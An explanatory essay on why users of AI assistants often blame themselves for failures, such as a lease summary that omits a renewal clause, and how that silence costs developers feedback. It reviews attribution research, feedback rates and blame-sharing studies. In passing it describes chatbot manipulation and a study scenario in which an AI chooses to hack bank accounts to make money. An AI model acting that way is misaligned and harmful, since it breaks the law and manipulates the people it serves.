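# When users blame themselves for AI failures, and the feedback that is lost

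## How a failure becomes a report, or does not

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text in reply to a request. These assistants make mistakes, and their developers learn of some of them from users. A user who gets a bad answer may press a thumbs-down button, complain in the chat, rephrase the request or close the window. Her choice depends partly on what she thinks went wrong.

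In psychology, an attribution is a person's judgment of what or who caused an outcome. Users who blame themselves attribute the failure, rightly or wrongly, to their own wording, skill or speech. They then have little reason to complain, so the developer may never hear of the failure. Researchers have measured how people assign blame and how rarely users send feedback, but the amount of feedback lost to self-blame has to be inferred from those two sets of findings.

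In an everyday case, a woman about to rent a small shop pastes the lease into an assistant and asks for a summary. The summary gives the rent, the deposit, the length of the lease and who pays for repairs. It leaves out a clause that renews the lease for another year unless she gives notice ninety days before it ends. That evening she comes across the clause in the paper copy and thinks she should have asked for it.

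A failure is an output or action of the assistant that does not do what the user reasonably asked, whether or not she notices. The missing clause qualifies, since anyone who asks for a summary of a lease wants to know how to get out of it. For the developer to learn from the failure, five things have to happen:

1. The failure occurs.
2. The user notices it.
3. She attributes it to something or someone.
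4. She acts on that attribution.
5. The developer records what she did and uses it.

In the sociology of law, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes a similar path from injury to legal dispute. The injured person first has to see that she has suffered an injury (naming), then hold someone else at fault for it (blaming), then ask that party for a remedy (claiming). Most cases drop out early, before they reach a court. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation, for instance, long regarded bad lungs as a normal part of the job, and while they did, they had no claim to bring. The paper defines a grievance as requiring the fault of another person or organisation, so someone who blames herself for the injury drops out at the second stage. Pressing a thumbs-down is far easier than suing, and the share of cases that drop out may differ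 for chatbots, but the sequence fits the tenant's case well.

### The omission, and whether she notices it

Omissions of this kind happen, but how often depends heavily on who measures them and how. *ContractEval* (2025) measured how often models answered that a commercial contract had "no related clause" when it had one. The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7% for two versions of GPT-4.1 and above 30% for one small open model. Those models are now old. The test was also easier than the tenant's request, because it asked the model to find a particular clause.

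*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) is closer to her case. In that study, 22 participants asked a chat tool a total of 368 questions about websites' privacy policies. The researchers read every answer and found that in 12 of them, about one in thirty, the model had ignored or left out relevant information "unless explicitly asked". *OmitEHR* (2026) found a far higher rate in medicine. Two clinicians reviewed possible omissions that software had picked out of 25 LLM-written summaries of hospital stays, and in 24 of the summaries they agreed on at least one that mattered clinically. Much of the gap is probably due to how the omissions were found, since a tool that searches a whole patient record for missing facts will find more than a person reading short answers.

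This first step is also difficult because every summary leaves things out, and somebody has to decide which omissions count as failures. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) had two leading models grade the importance of the same details from medical consultations. The two agreed barely more than chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, another pair of models reached 0.66. A developer without such a rubric can read the tenant's summary and see nothing wrong with it.

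Then the tenant has to notice the failure. A missing clause is harder to notice than a false statement because the summary still reads well without it. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) makes this point about privacy policies, where an answer can look complete because it directly addresses the question. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, likewise suggests that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. However, Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. But reviewing the notes was those physicians' task, whereas the tenant used a summary to avoid reading the lease closely.

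Software does not yet reliably detect omissions. Developers often use a second model to judge the first one's output. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of such a judge on pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one flawed, and counted how often the judge scored the flawed note lower. The designs did so for 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered content, but for only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. A user who notices an omission therefore has information that the developer cannot easily get elsewhere.

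### What she blames

An attribution is internal when a person explains an outcome by her own effort, skill or way of putting the question, and external when she explains it by anything else, such as the assistant, the company behind it or a badly drafted lease. "I should have asked for that" is an internal attribution. We would normally expect an external one after a failure, because people tend to take credit for success and blame something else for failure, a tendency known as the self-serving bias.

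Cause, responsibility and blame are different judgments, and studies often measure them separately. The tenant's short request and the assistant's choice of what to include both caused the omission, in the sense that changing either would have prevented it. Blame adds the judgment that somebody fell short, though the word also has a weaker sense. Brink and Nelkin (2024) note that people can blame the weather for a road closure, but nobody holds the weather to account. A user who says she blames the chatbot may likewise mean only that it caused the problem.

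"Responsibility" is the least useful of the three words. In everyday speech it often means a duty to see that something goes right. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, left it out of their model as "hopelessly equivocal" because earlier studies had used it to mean causing an event, intending it, having a duty to prevent it or deserving blame. When a survey asks who was responsible for an AI's mistake, it helps to check which of these meanings the respondents had in mind.

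In the model that Malle and colleagues propose instead, people judge blame in a fixed order. A person notices that something has violated a norm, asks whether an agent caused it, and then asks whether the agent meant to. If not, blame depends on whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether the agent could have. The tenant thinks she should have prevented the omission, and she could have done so by typing one more line. If she also believes that an assistant can only answer what people type, then by her reasoning the assistant could not have prevented the omission, and she has no reason to blame it. The model describes how people judge other people, so applying it to oneself and to software is a conjecture, though a natural one.

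People can see an AI system as a cause of harm without blaming it to the same degree. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) gave participants a story in which a user tells an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts and the AI does so. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI at 62 as a cause of the losses but only 47 for blame, and rated the user at 82 and 87. Outsiders judging a crime are in a very different position from a tenant judging her own request. Still, the result shows how someone can agree that the assistant produced the bad outcome and put most of the fault on the person who gave the instructions.

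Research on illness and accidents uses the psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman's distinction between two kinds of self-blame, set out in Glinder and Compas (1999). Behavioural self-blame is about something one did ("I worded it badly"), while characterological self-blame is about what one is like ("I'm hopeless with these things"). Janoff-Bulman hypothesised that the second kind is linked to helplessness, the belief that one can do nothing to change. A user who blames their behaviour would presumably try again with a better request, and one who blames their character might give up, but neither has much reason to write to the developer.

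Users who don't blame themselves do not always blame the developer either. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked people who was responsible for manipulative behaviour by chatbots. In one scenario, 22 participants named the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. In another, 13 named the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Since so few blamed the user, self-blame is unlikely to be the usual response to manipulation. But when participants had not noticed the manipulation, or saw it as normal, they more often held the model or users responsible.

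### When she is right

Users are sometimes right to blame themselves, because some answers fail only because the request was vague. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan, which no assistant could have known. The researchers had a model sort the complaints and corrections in real conversations. It judged that 47.9% contained something that would apply to every user asking the same question, and that most of the rest concerned what the particular user wanted.

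The quality of users' requests seems to explain little of their negative feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, scored requests in two large collections of conversations. In LMSYS, where people mostly came to test and compare models, the requests that led to negative feedback scored slightly lower than requests picked at random. In WildChat, where people came with everyday tasks, there was no such difference in scores.

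The tenant's case falls between the vegan recipe and a plain error. She could have asked about renewal, but a competent person summarising a lease would have mentioned it anyway. A better assistant would have too, or would have asked what she was worried about. She is partly right to blame herself, but the developer still has something to fix. The useful question is whether the developer learns of failures that a better assistant would have avoided, including the many in which the user may be partly at fault.

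### What she does about it

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgment that a user sends to the developer, such as a thumbs-down, a rating or a written report. Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what the user says or does next. Liu and colleagues use four negative kinds, in which the user rephrases the request, says that the answer was wrong, says how to correct it, or asks for missing information. Implicit feedback can also be nonverbal. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and, through webcams, where people looked on the screen.

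Users very rarely give explicit feedback. *UXBench* (2026) reports 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with an AI assistant, against 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. Some of these 15,110 requests will have come from users who just wanted another version, but even if nine in ten did, the rest would outnumber the dislikes by more than twenty to one. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found explicit feedback similarly rare at Google, where 372 users of the coding assistant Cider Chat rated about 0.6% of its turns over nine weeks.

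This silence has causes other than self-blame. Some users never notice the failure, and others blame the assistant but do not bother to say so. The Cider Chat figure covers thumbs up as well as thumbs down, and nobody withholds praise out of self-blame, so indifference to the buttons must account for a large part of it. Several participants interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) could not put the problem into words, and some stopped giving feedback once the assistant had got basic things wrong more than twice. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a set of design questions, adds that people may keep quiet if they cannot tell who will read their feedback or what it will change.

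These users all look the same in a count of thumbs-downs, but they need different remedies. A simpler feedback form may persuade users who could not be bothered to report a failure. It does nothing for those who did not notice the error, and probably little for those who think the error was theirs. Felstiner and colleagues similarly suspected that cheaper access to courts would mostly help people who were already in a dispute.

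Self-blame may leave more of a trace in implicit feedback. If the tenant goes back to the chat and types "does the lease renew automatically?", she identifies the detail the summary lacked, but she phrases it as a new question rather than a complaint.

### What the developer records and uses

Developers use feedback for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples or judgments. With explicit feedback, they can train the model towards answers that users rated well and away from those rated badly. With implicit feedback, a person or, usually, another model must first identify which messages are feedback, and many can be missed. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for this task, it found only 36% of the user turns that human readers had marked as feedback. A current model would presumably do better, though a question like the tenant's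 is hard even for a person to classify.

The other main use of feedback is spotting incidents. An incident is a failure, or a cluster of failures with one cause, that does or could do harm and requires the developer to act. A few written reports that describe the same missing clause can point directly to a cause. Implicit feedback is less specific. If users suddenly start rephrasing their requests about leases after an update, something has probably changed, but a person still has to read the conversations to find out what. Either way, the number of lost reports depends on how many failures there were and how likely each was to be reported.

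A conversation that simply stops is the hardest to use as feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and its explanation is that satisfied users tend to leave without comment. A system described in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) therefore treats silence and moving on as no clear verdict. This rule is sensible, but it also discards whatever a self-blaming user's silence might have meant. In the Cider Chat data, about a third of conversations had only one user message, so there was no later message to interpret. If the tenant reads the clause on paper and never reopens the chat, her conversation will also contain only a request and a fluent summary.

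## When people blame the computer and when they blame themselves

The tenant who missed the renewal clause blamed her own request. Research on the self-serving bias suggests she would have blamed the assistant instead. But Don Norman, a cognitive scientist, argues in *The Design of Everyday Things* (first published in 1988) that people who struggle with badly designed objects usually blame themselves. If he is right, many users who notice a failure will not report it.

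### Why people would blame the machine

Psychologists have offered several explanations for the self-serving bias, and Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, conclude that all of them contribute. The most familiar is self-esteem. People feel better about themselves when they take credit for a success and worse when they accept blame for a failure. Consistent with this, the bias is stronger when more is at stake for a person's self-image. In one experiment, participants explained their test results in a more self-serving way when they believed the test was well validated than when they believed it was new and unproven.

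People also want to look good to others, which can lead them to take either more or less of the credit or blame. Someone who claims too much credit comes across as boastful, and people with high social anxiety take more of the blame for a failure when they expect experts to evaluate them immediately. A person using an assistant alone has no audience, so this motive probably matters less there than in a laboratory.

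Other explanations don't involve vanity. People usually expect to succeed, and when they do, they don't ask why. When they fail, they look for a cause, and they tend to pass over their own ability and effort because those were their reasons for expecting success. Shepperd and colleagues give the example of a boy who asks a girl out. She says no, so he smartens himself up and asks again, then tries once more with a new haircut and flowers. If she still says no, he can reasonably conclude that the problem is not with him. A user who has reworded a request four times might likewise conclude that the problem is with the assistant.

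This reasoning applies only to people who expect to do well. Among people who expect to do badly, the bias is weaker and may even reverse. This exception is important for software because many people expect to do badly with it.

Still, the bias does appear with machines. *Causal attributions on service outcomes by self-service technology users* surveyed students at a large university in the American Midwest about scenarios in which a customer uses a self-service machine. The students gave more internal causes for good outcomes than for bad ones. However, they were judging a scenario, which may not feel much like using a machine that has just failed.

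### Why people would blame themselves

Norman's evidence comes mostly from watching people and talking to them. In a section of the book called "Falsely Blaming Yourself", he describes studying errors with equipment ranging from light switches to nuclear power plants. People often felt guilty and either hid the error or called themselves stupid. If the task looked simple, they kept blaming themselves even after he pointed out that the design was at fault and that others made the same mistake. Norman notes that people don't normally explain their own failures this way.

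Norman's best example concerns a computer company that asked him to evaluate a new product. The keyboard had a "return" key and an "enter" key, and anyone who pressed the wrong one lost the last few minutes of work. Norman did this often and told the designer that other users probably did too. The designer replied that nobody else had ever complained, although the company's secretaries had been using the system for months. The two of them asked the secretaries, who said they made the mistake a lot. The company had encouraged the secretaries to report every problem, and they did so when the system stopped working or did something strange. But they knew which key they were meant to press, so they blamed themselves for this mistake and never reported it.

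This anecdote is a clear case of self-blame removing feedback, though a single office can't show how common the problem is. The secretaries noticed the failure and had a way to report it, which they used for other problems. The designer took their silence as evidence that the keyboard was fine.

Norman argues that if a task looks easy and nobody else seems to have trouble with it, a person who fails will suspect herself. Her reasoning is sensible, and it fits the view of Harold Kelley, one of the founders of attribution theory, that people judge causes partly by whether others get the same result. But her information about other people is wrong, because those who blame themselves keep quiet about it, and each goes on believing that nobody else has trouble. Norman calls this a "conspiracy of silence". Chat assistants seem likely to produce it, since people mostly use them alone and they appear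 to require only typing.

People also get used to faulty software. Someone whose word processor freezes every week may stop thinking of the freeze as a defect, much as the shipyard workers regarded bad lungs as part of the job. That explains why she doesn't blame the software. It may also lead her to blame herself, because once she takes the freeze for granted, she thinks only her own behaviour could have been different, and she tells herself that she should have saved her work. This is a conjecture, though it fits the secretaries' attitude to their keyboard.

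Repeated failure can also convince people that they will never be able to do the task, so they stop trying. Psychologists call this learned helplessness, and Norman thinks it helps explain self-blame. *Am I Getting It or Not?* (Ziamou, Gould and Venkatesh, 2010) draws on earlier psychology to argue, similarly, that people who keep failing find it hard to go on blaming something else, so they start to blame themselves and may give up for fear of failing again. In the study, 37 business students who had never used a handheld organiser thought aloud while they learned the special handwriting it could recognise. The paper concludes that the way people explained their failures was one of three things that hindered learning.

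The two accounts therefore differ on what repeated failure does. After several attempts, the boy with the flowers decides that he is not the problem, while a student whose organiser can't read her writing may decide that she is. This could be because they have different beliefs about whether other people succeed. The student presumably assumes that the organiser works for everyone else who bought one, whereas the boy has no reason to think that another suitor would have done better. If so, a user who has reworded a request four times will blame herself when she thinks other people get good answers from the assistant, and will blame the assistant when she doesn't.

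### Experiments with computers and software helpers

Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are Computers Scapegoats?*, studied when people blame a computer for a failure and when they credit it with a success. They divided 80 participants equally among eight conditions, which varied whether the outcome was good or bad, how much control the user had over it, and whether the computer's "personality" was similar to the user's. (Nass's research group typically gave computers a personality by wording their messages assertively or timidly.) Participants with a similar computer blamed it less and themselves more for bad outcomes, and gave it more credit for good ones, than participants with a dissimilar computer.

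By contrast, participants who had more control tended to attribute the outcome to themselves, whether it was good or bad. With only ten people in each condition, the size of these effects is uncertain, but the result for control seems especially relevant to chat assistants. A user who writes her own request has more control over the outcome than one who picks from a menu, so she has more reason to think she caused a bad answer.

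Moon's *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003) found a weaker self-serving bias among people who had disclosed personal information to the computer. Many people now tell chat assistants about their health, work and families. If Moon's result carries over to chat assistants, these users will be more willing than others to accept blame when something goes wrong.

Serenko (2007), in *Are interface agents scapegoats?*, ran another pair of experiments, with 202 Microsoft Office users, on the software's animated helpers, such as the paper clip. Users did not consistently show a self-serving bias, in which they would credit themselves for good outcomes and blame the helper for bad ones. They gave the helper more credit and more blame when it acted more on its own.

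In an earlier experiment, *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, Serenko and Cocosila (2004) asked 30 students to imagine four situations. In two of them, the student wants to stop a table in Word from breaking across pages and types keywords into the help menu for the helper to look up. Either the helper finds the answer, or the student spends ten minutes trying different keywords without finding it. In the other two, the helper pops up uninvited with a tip about keyboard shortcuts, which is either useful or distracting. The students wrote down the main cause of each outcome.

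| Situation | The user's own ability | The helper | The help menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search succeeds | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| Keyword search fails | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Uninvited tip is useful | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Uninvited tip is a distraction | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The students showed little sign of self-serving bias, which would have led them to mention their own ability much more often after a success than after a failure. For the keyword search they mentioned it slightly less often after a success, and for the tip the difference was small. With so few students, a single answer moves these percentages by three or four points. The students' ratings of who was responsible also did not differ significantly between success and failure. Their answers differed more between the two kinds of help. They mostly named the helper when it had interrupted them, and named themselves much more often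 when they had started the exchange.

The failed keyword search is much like a failed request to a chat assistant. In both, the user chooses the words, gets nothing useful, tries other words and eventually gives up. Although the helper had found nothing in ten minutes, the most common explanation was still the student's own weak grasp of the software.

### The treasure hunt

In a more recent experiment, people used an app rather than imagining one. For *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022) asked 31 students to find three hidden treasures as fast as they could with a navigation app, and encouraged them to think of the app as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, each student received a randomly assigned report that ranked them either first out of 74 players or 68th, with the lower ranking accompanied by the remark "Not fast enough". The students then rated on a seven-point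 scale how much they agreed that "the app deliberately acted in the given way" and that "I felt that I had control over the game process".

Winners and losers did not differ significantly on either question. For the app, the p-value was 0.15, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. For the students' own control, it was 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. The researchers took this second result as a hint of self-serving bias.

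They did find an interaction with sociability, the inclination to seek out other people's company, which they had measured beforehand with nine questions. The effect of winning or losing depended on how sociable the student was. Less sociable students reported more control after winning than after losing, as the bias predicts. But these students also saw less intention in the app after losing, when someone looking for something to blame would be expected to see more. This second interaction narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). The more sociable students rated both the app and themselves fairly high whatever the result.

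With about fifteen people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly one standard deviation, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there was no bias. The interaction with sociability would also need replicating before anyone relied on it, because it depends on a handful of less sociable students in each group and the analysis adjusted for five other variables, including age, gender and how often the students used maps.

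The wording of the questions is probably a worse problem, because neither is about who was at fault. A student who thought a bug in the app had sent her the wrong way would disagree that the app acted deliberately, and so would a student who thought it had worked perfectly. A student who felt she had no control might blame the app for misdirecting her or herself for getting lost. The researchers used only one question for each judgment, so they could not check the answers against answers to similar questions.

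A student could also lose without the app failing. The bad news was only a ranking, which had no consequences. Jia and colleagues suggest that this may be why the losers had so little motive to play down their own part in the result.

### Sharing the blame with an AI colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people will take on responsibility when they could have left it with an AI. Across four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. An audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The first member was always human, and the second was either an AI system or another human. The story didn't indicate which member had made the mistake.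 Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, with higher numbers putting more of it on the first member.

In three of the experiments, some or all of the participants imagined that they were that first member. These participants took seven to ten points more responsibility when their teammate was an AI. In the third experiment, the average was 59 with an AI and 48 with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to autonomy. They suggest that people see an AI as working within limits set by others, so the human looks like the one who could have decided otherwise. Ratings of autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect in the one experiment that measured them.

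The self-serving bias was still there, however. In the fourth experiment, some participants judged themselves and others judged an employee called Jo. They gave Jo 64 points and themselves 56 when the teammate was an AI, and 55 and 45 when the teammate was human. People were eight to ten points easier on themselves than on Jo, but having an AI teammate raised the points they gave themselves by about the same amount.

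The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. Answers varied much more when the teammate was an AI than when it was a colleague (in the third experiment, the standard deviations were 24 and 15). People who worked with a colleague mostly split responsibility about evenly, while some who worked with an AI must have put most of it on the AI.

Unlike someone asking a chatbot about a lease, a loan officer has a job to get loans right. When participants called themselves responsible, they may therefore have meant that they would have to answer for the mistake, not that they had made it. They were also reading a story, and the study did not test whether they would have reported the error to anyone. Even so, they had an untrusted machine to blame and no evidence against themselves, so the self-serving bias should have been strong.

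### What seems to decide between them

The results may conflict because the circumstances of a failure determine whether people blame the computer or themselves. Four circumstances seem to matter, but most of these experiments varied only one or two of them, so the importance of each is unclear.

One factor in whom people blame is how much the failure threatens their self-esteem. In *When the robot criticizes you... Self-serving bias in human-robot interaction*, a robot secretly controlled by an experimenter taught 63 participants a physical movement and then gave each of them a good, neutral or bad evaluation. Participants who got a bad evaluation tended to dismiss it and blame the robot, while those who got a good one took the credit. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms*, the marketing professor Stefano Puntoni describes a similar pattern when companies decide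 on customers' requests. Customers take the decision as a judgment of themselves, and they blame the decision-maker when the answer is no.

Most requests to an assistant involve no such judgment. A poor summary of a lease doesn't reflect badly on the tenant, so she can easily admit "I should have asked for that." Self-blame may therefore be most common in small everyday failures that don't threaten the user's pride. A student whose essay an assistant has just called muddled is more likely to decide that the assistant is useless.

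How close people feel to the machine also affects whom they blame. Huang (2021) ran experiments that presented a virtual assistant as either the customer's partner or a servant. People saw the partner more as an extension of themselves, which made them less inclined to take credit for successes and blame the assistant for failures. But they did not seem to rate the assistant any better after a failure. A company that presents its assistant as a partner might therefore hear fewer accusations from users who are just as disappointed.

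People also seem more willing to blame themselves when they think they could do better next time, though the evidence for this is indirect. Moon and Nass's participants took more of the blame when they had more control, and in *Online service failure, consumer attributions and expectations*, an experiment about airlines and banks, online customers blamed themselves more for service failures than offline customers did. Someone who books a flight online does much of an agent's work, so she can usually think of something she might have done differently.

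A user of a chat assistant can nearly always try again by typing another message. If she blames her wording, she can change it, and this often works. If several attempts fail, she may eventually blame the assistant. But she may also move from "I worded it badly" to "I'm hopeless with these things", the kind of self-blame that Janoff-Bulman linked to helplessness.

Finally, people are more likely to blame the machine when they can see that it did something wrong. Carro and Lagnado's participants mostly blamed the user who had told an AI to hack bank accounts. In another version, the user set a harmless goal and the AI chose illegal means by itself, and participants rated the AI higher than the user, both as a cause and for blame. The loan stories did not make clear who had made the mistake, and there the human took on extra responsibility. Similarly, Norman's secretaries reported the system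 when it visibly misbehaved, but not when a badly designed keyboard led them to press the wrong key.

The tenant has no visible error to point to. Every sentence in her summary is true, and her own request never mentioned renewal.

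## How perceived agency shifts blame

Perceived agency is how much a person sees a tool as deciding and acting on its own, whether or not it does. The tenant might blame her own request less if she thought the assistant had read the whole lease and decided what she needed to know.

Some researchers have tried to change perceived agency by making machines seem more autonomous or more human. Others have studied perceived control, which is how much users feel they determined the outcome. Autonomy and control both seem to affect blame, while a human appearance seems to matter much less.

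### How autonomous the machine seems

People generally blame a machine more when they believe it runs itself. In a study by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan (2019), reported in NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, 164 people read about workplace accidents and divided the blame among a human, a robot and the surroundings. Participants gave the robot almost as little blame as the surroundings when a human operated it, but almost as much as the human when the robot was autonomous and the human only monitored it.

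Changing only a machine's label can change how much people blame it. In *Hazardous machinery*, readers saw more agency in a machine involved in an accident, and blamed it more, when the story called it an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine".

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart varied how much a robot could understand. Their 347 participants read about Jarvis, a farm robot that uses a new fertiliser despite calculating a 20% chance that it will pollute the groundwater. The simplest Jarvis has no concept of pollution or human health. A second version has both concepts and can reason about what people think, and a third also has something like emotions. Participants blamed the simplest version much less than the other two, which they blamed about equally. Chat assistants discuss pollution, health and feelings fluently, so most users would probably credit them with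 much more understanding than the simplest Jarvis has.

A machine's behaviour can also suggest agency. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, Van der Woerdt and Haselager showed 63 people videos of a small humanoid robot failing at simple tasks. In one version it drops a toy giraffe on the way to a box, and in the other it grips the giraffe properly and throws it away. On five-point scales, the apparent lack of effort raised perceived agency from 2.1 to 2.8 and blame from 1.6 to 2.0. The researchers note that the robot that threw the toy was also harder to predict, which could explain the difference. Even that robot received little blame. An assistant's wrong answer usually looks more like a lack of ability than a lack of effort.

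People can see agency in a machine without blaming it. In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students, and 83% thought that computers could make decisions, have intentions or both. Only 21% consistently blamed the computer in two stories about computer errors, one in which a cancer patient received too much radiation and one in which an employer's system rejected a qualified applicant. Blame did not differ significantly depending on whether the computer ran by itself, a junior employee operated it or an expert oversaw it, but with at most six students blaming the computer, the study could hardly have detected a difference.

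When explaining why they blamed the computer, the students almost always said that it had played a part in the events, whereas they mostly blamed people for falling below a reasonable standard. Some of the blame for the computer was therefore probably the weaker, causal kind that people also direct at the weather.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, had even less success in changing blame by making an AI seem more autonomous. In the last of their three studies, 538 people read about a medical AI that decides which patients to treat first. The researchers told some of them that the system had learned to do this without explicit rules from its developer. This hardly changed how autonomous people thought the system was, and it did not change how much they blamed it.

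Across all three studies, blame for the AI depended mainly on whether people thought a machine could be blamed. Those who thought it couldn't gave the AI almost no blame, while those who thought it could blamed the AI about as much as its developer and user. This finding is partly circular, because the researchers took these views from participants' explanations of their blame ratings. Still, people may already have firm opinions about AI that one sentence in a story or product description will not change.

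### Whether the user's share goes down

For feedback, how much a user blames the assistant matters less than whether doing so makes her blame herself less. Christoforakos, Borodkow and Diefenbach (2020), in *Who gets the fame, who is to blame?*, looked for this trade-off among 266 people who designed a birthday card with an online program. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how responsible they and the program were for the finished card. They also rated how much control each had over the design, as a measure of autonomy.

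The more autonomy people saw in the program, the more responsible they held it. The standardised coefficient was 0.39, meaning that people who rated its autonomy one standard deviation higher rated its responsibility 0.39 standard deviations higher on average. People who held the program more responsible tended to hold themselves less responsible, though the correlation was only −0.30. The link between users' own control and their own responsibility was stronger, at 0.54.

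These correlations do not show that making the program more autonomous would make users feel less responsible, because the researchers did not vary its autonomy. Users who followed more of its tips might truthfully have rated it higher for both control and responsibility. Nothing had gone wrong with the birthday cards, so people had little reason to find fault or protect their self-esteem, and their ratings may not predict whom they would blame for a failure.

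The experiments that varied how advanced the machine was give only weak evidence of a trade-off. In Kneer and Stuart's study, participants blamed the company that owned Jarvis somewhat less when the robot was more sophisticated, but the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). In *Hazardous machinery*, people blamed the humans responsible for safe operation about the same amount whether the harm involved a robot or a plain machine.

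The human's share of the blame may fall only when the human does less of the task. The people in charge of safety in *Hazardous machinery* had the same duty however clever the machine was. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared people who drove a car or fought as soldiers with people who left the driving or fighting to a machine. Participants blamed the first group more, and they shifted blame to others as the humans became less involved in the harm. If this explanation is right, a user will blame herself less when the assistant leaves her less to do, but calling it an "agent" will not have the same effect.

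In *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006), people played a cooperative game with a robot. According to van der Woerdt and Haselager, players gave more of the responsibility for accuracy to a robot that moved by itself than to one that followed their instructions. Players also lost control when the robot moved by itself, as users usually do when real products act independently.

Kim and Hinds also varied transparency, meaning whether the robot explained its behaviour. According to Lima and colleagues, a machine's explanation of its mistake lowered the blame on its users, but in their own studies, simple explanations made no difference to the blame on AI systems, their developers or their users. An explanation may help only when it tells people something about the cause of the mistake that they could not see for themselves.

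### How human it seems

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004), 292 students spent about twenty minutes collecting parts with a partner called Chip, who knew where everything was. For each student, Chip was either a man, a robot with a face, hair and clothes, or the same robot in a metal casing. One man played the human Chip and secretly operated both robots. The researchers built in problems, such as a drawer with too few parts and a misunderstanding that led Chip to give wrong directions. They gave every pair the same scores, from 72% to 100%, so the students had both success and failure to explain.

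Students who worked with the human-like robot felt less responsible for the task than those who worked with the machine-like one (a correlation of −0.18) and gave the robot more credit (0.20), but they did not blame it more (0.03). Students also did not blame the robots significantly more than the man. Rank had a somewhat larger effect on blame. Students blamed Chip more when the instructions called him their supervisor (0.17), although he behaved the same way in either role.

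The questions about responsibility asked whether students felt it was their job to perform well and that the task was theirs. These questions were about duty more than fault, so a user could feel that a friendly, human-seeming assistant shares the job and still be no more likely to blame it when the job goes wrong.

Christoforakos and colleagues found no effect of a human appearance either. Half of their card designers received instructions from an avatar that introduced itself as Tom and spoke in the first person, while the other half received plain text. The two groups held the program about equally responsible. However, the avatar made the program seem only slightly more human, and the average rating for human-likeness across both groups was about 2 out of 5.

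Van der Woerdt and Haselager, however, describe studies by Malle and others in which people judged drawings of agents facing moral dilemmas. People blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human for violating a norm, and blamed a mechanical-looking robot much less. The students who worked with a real robot were fetching parts, so looking human may matter more when people make moral judgments.

Chat assistants have no face, but they hold conversations and apologise for mistakes, which are stronger human cues than any Tom had. They also usually act more autonomously, so users may react to the autonomy and the human style together.

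### Following bad advice

When a machine recommends something, the user still makes the final choice. Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, asked people to imagine going to a shop for one phone but buying another on the advice of either a sales clerk or a website that used an algorithm. The phone they bought turned out to suit them less well. On a ten-point scale, people who had followed the website rated their responsibility for the choice at 6.6 on average, and people who had followed the clerk rated theirs at 8.4. When asked again about the purchase a year later in the story, they gave average ratings of 6.4 and 8.1.

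If people saw the clerk as more autonomous than the AI, we might expect them to blame themselves more after following the AI's advice. Nyilasy and colleagues found this pattern in their loan stories, where people took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI. Expected accuracy could explain the difference. Beretta and colleagues reasoned that people expect good technical advice from a machine, so following it seems reasonable. A clerk may have his own reasons for recommending a phone, and a customer who trusts him may feel that she should have known better. The loan officer in the other study shared a job with the AI and had not asked it for advice.

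But the phone result is weak. The researchers excluded more than half of their 85 participants, mostly for inconsistent answers or taking too long, which left 38. The difference in responsibility had a p-value of 0.09 the first time and 0.04 the second. Regret, guilt and disappointment did not differ significantly at either point. With that many comparisons, chance could easily produce one result below 0.05, so the much larger loan study deserves more weight.

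### When the AI chooses to break the law

Carro and Lagnado's experiments deal with AI systems more like today's. Their first study, with 50 people, used the story in which the user only asks for money and the AI chooses to hack bank accounts. The later studies, with about 160 people each, changed who decided what. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

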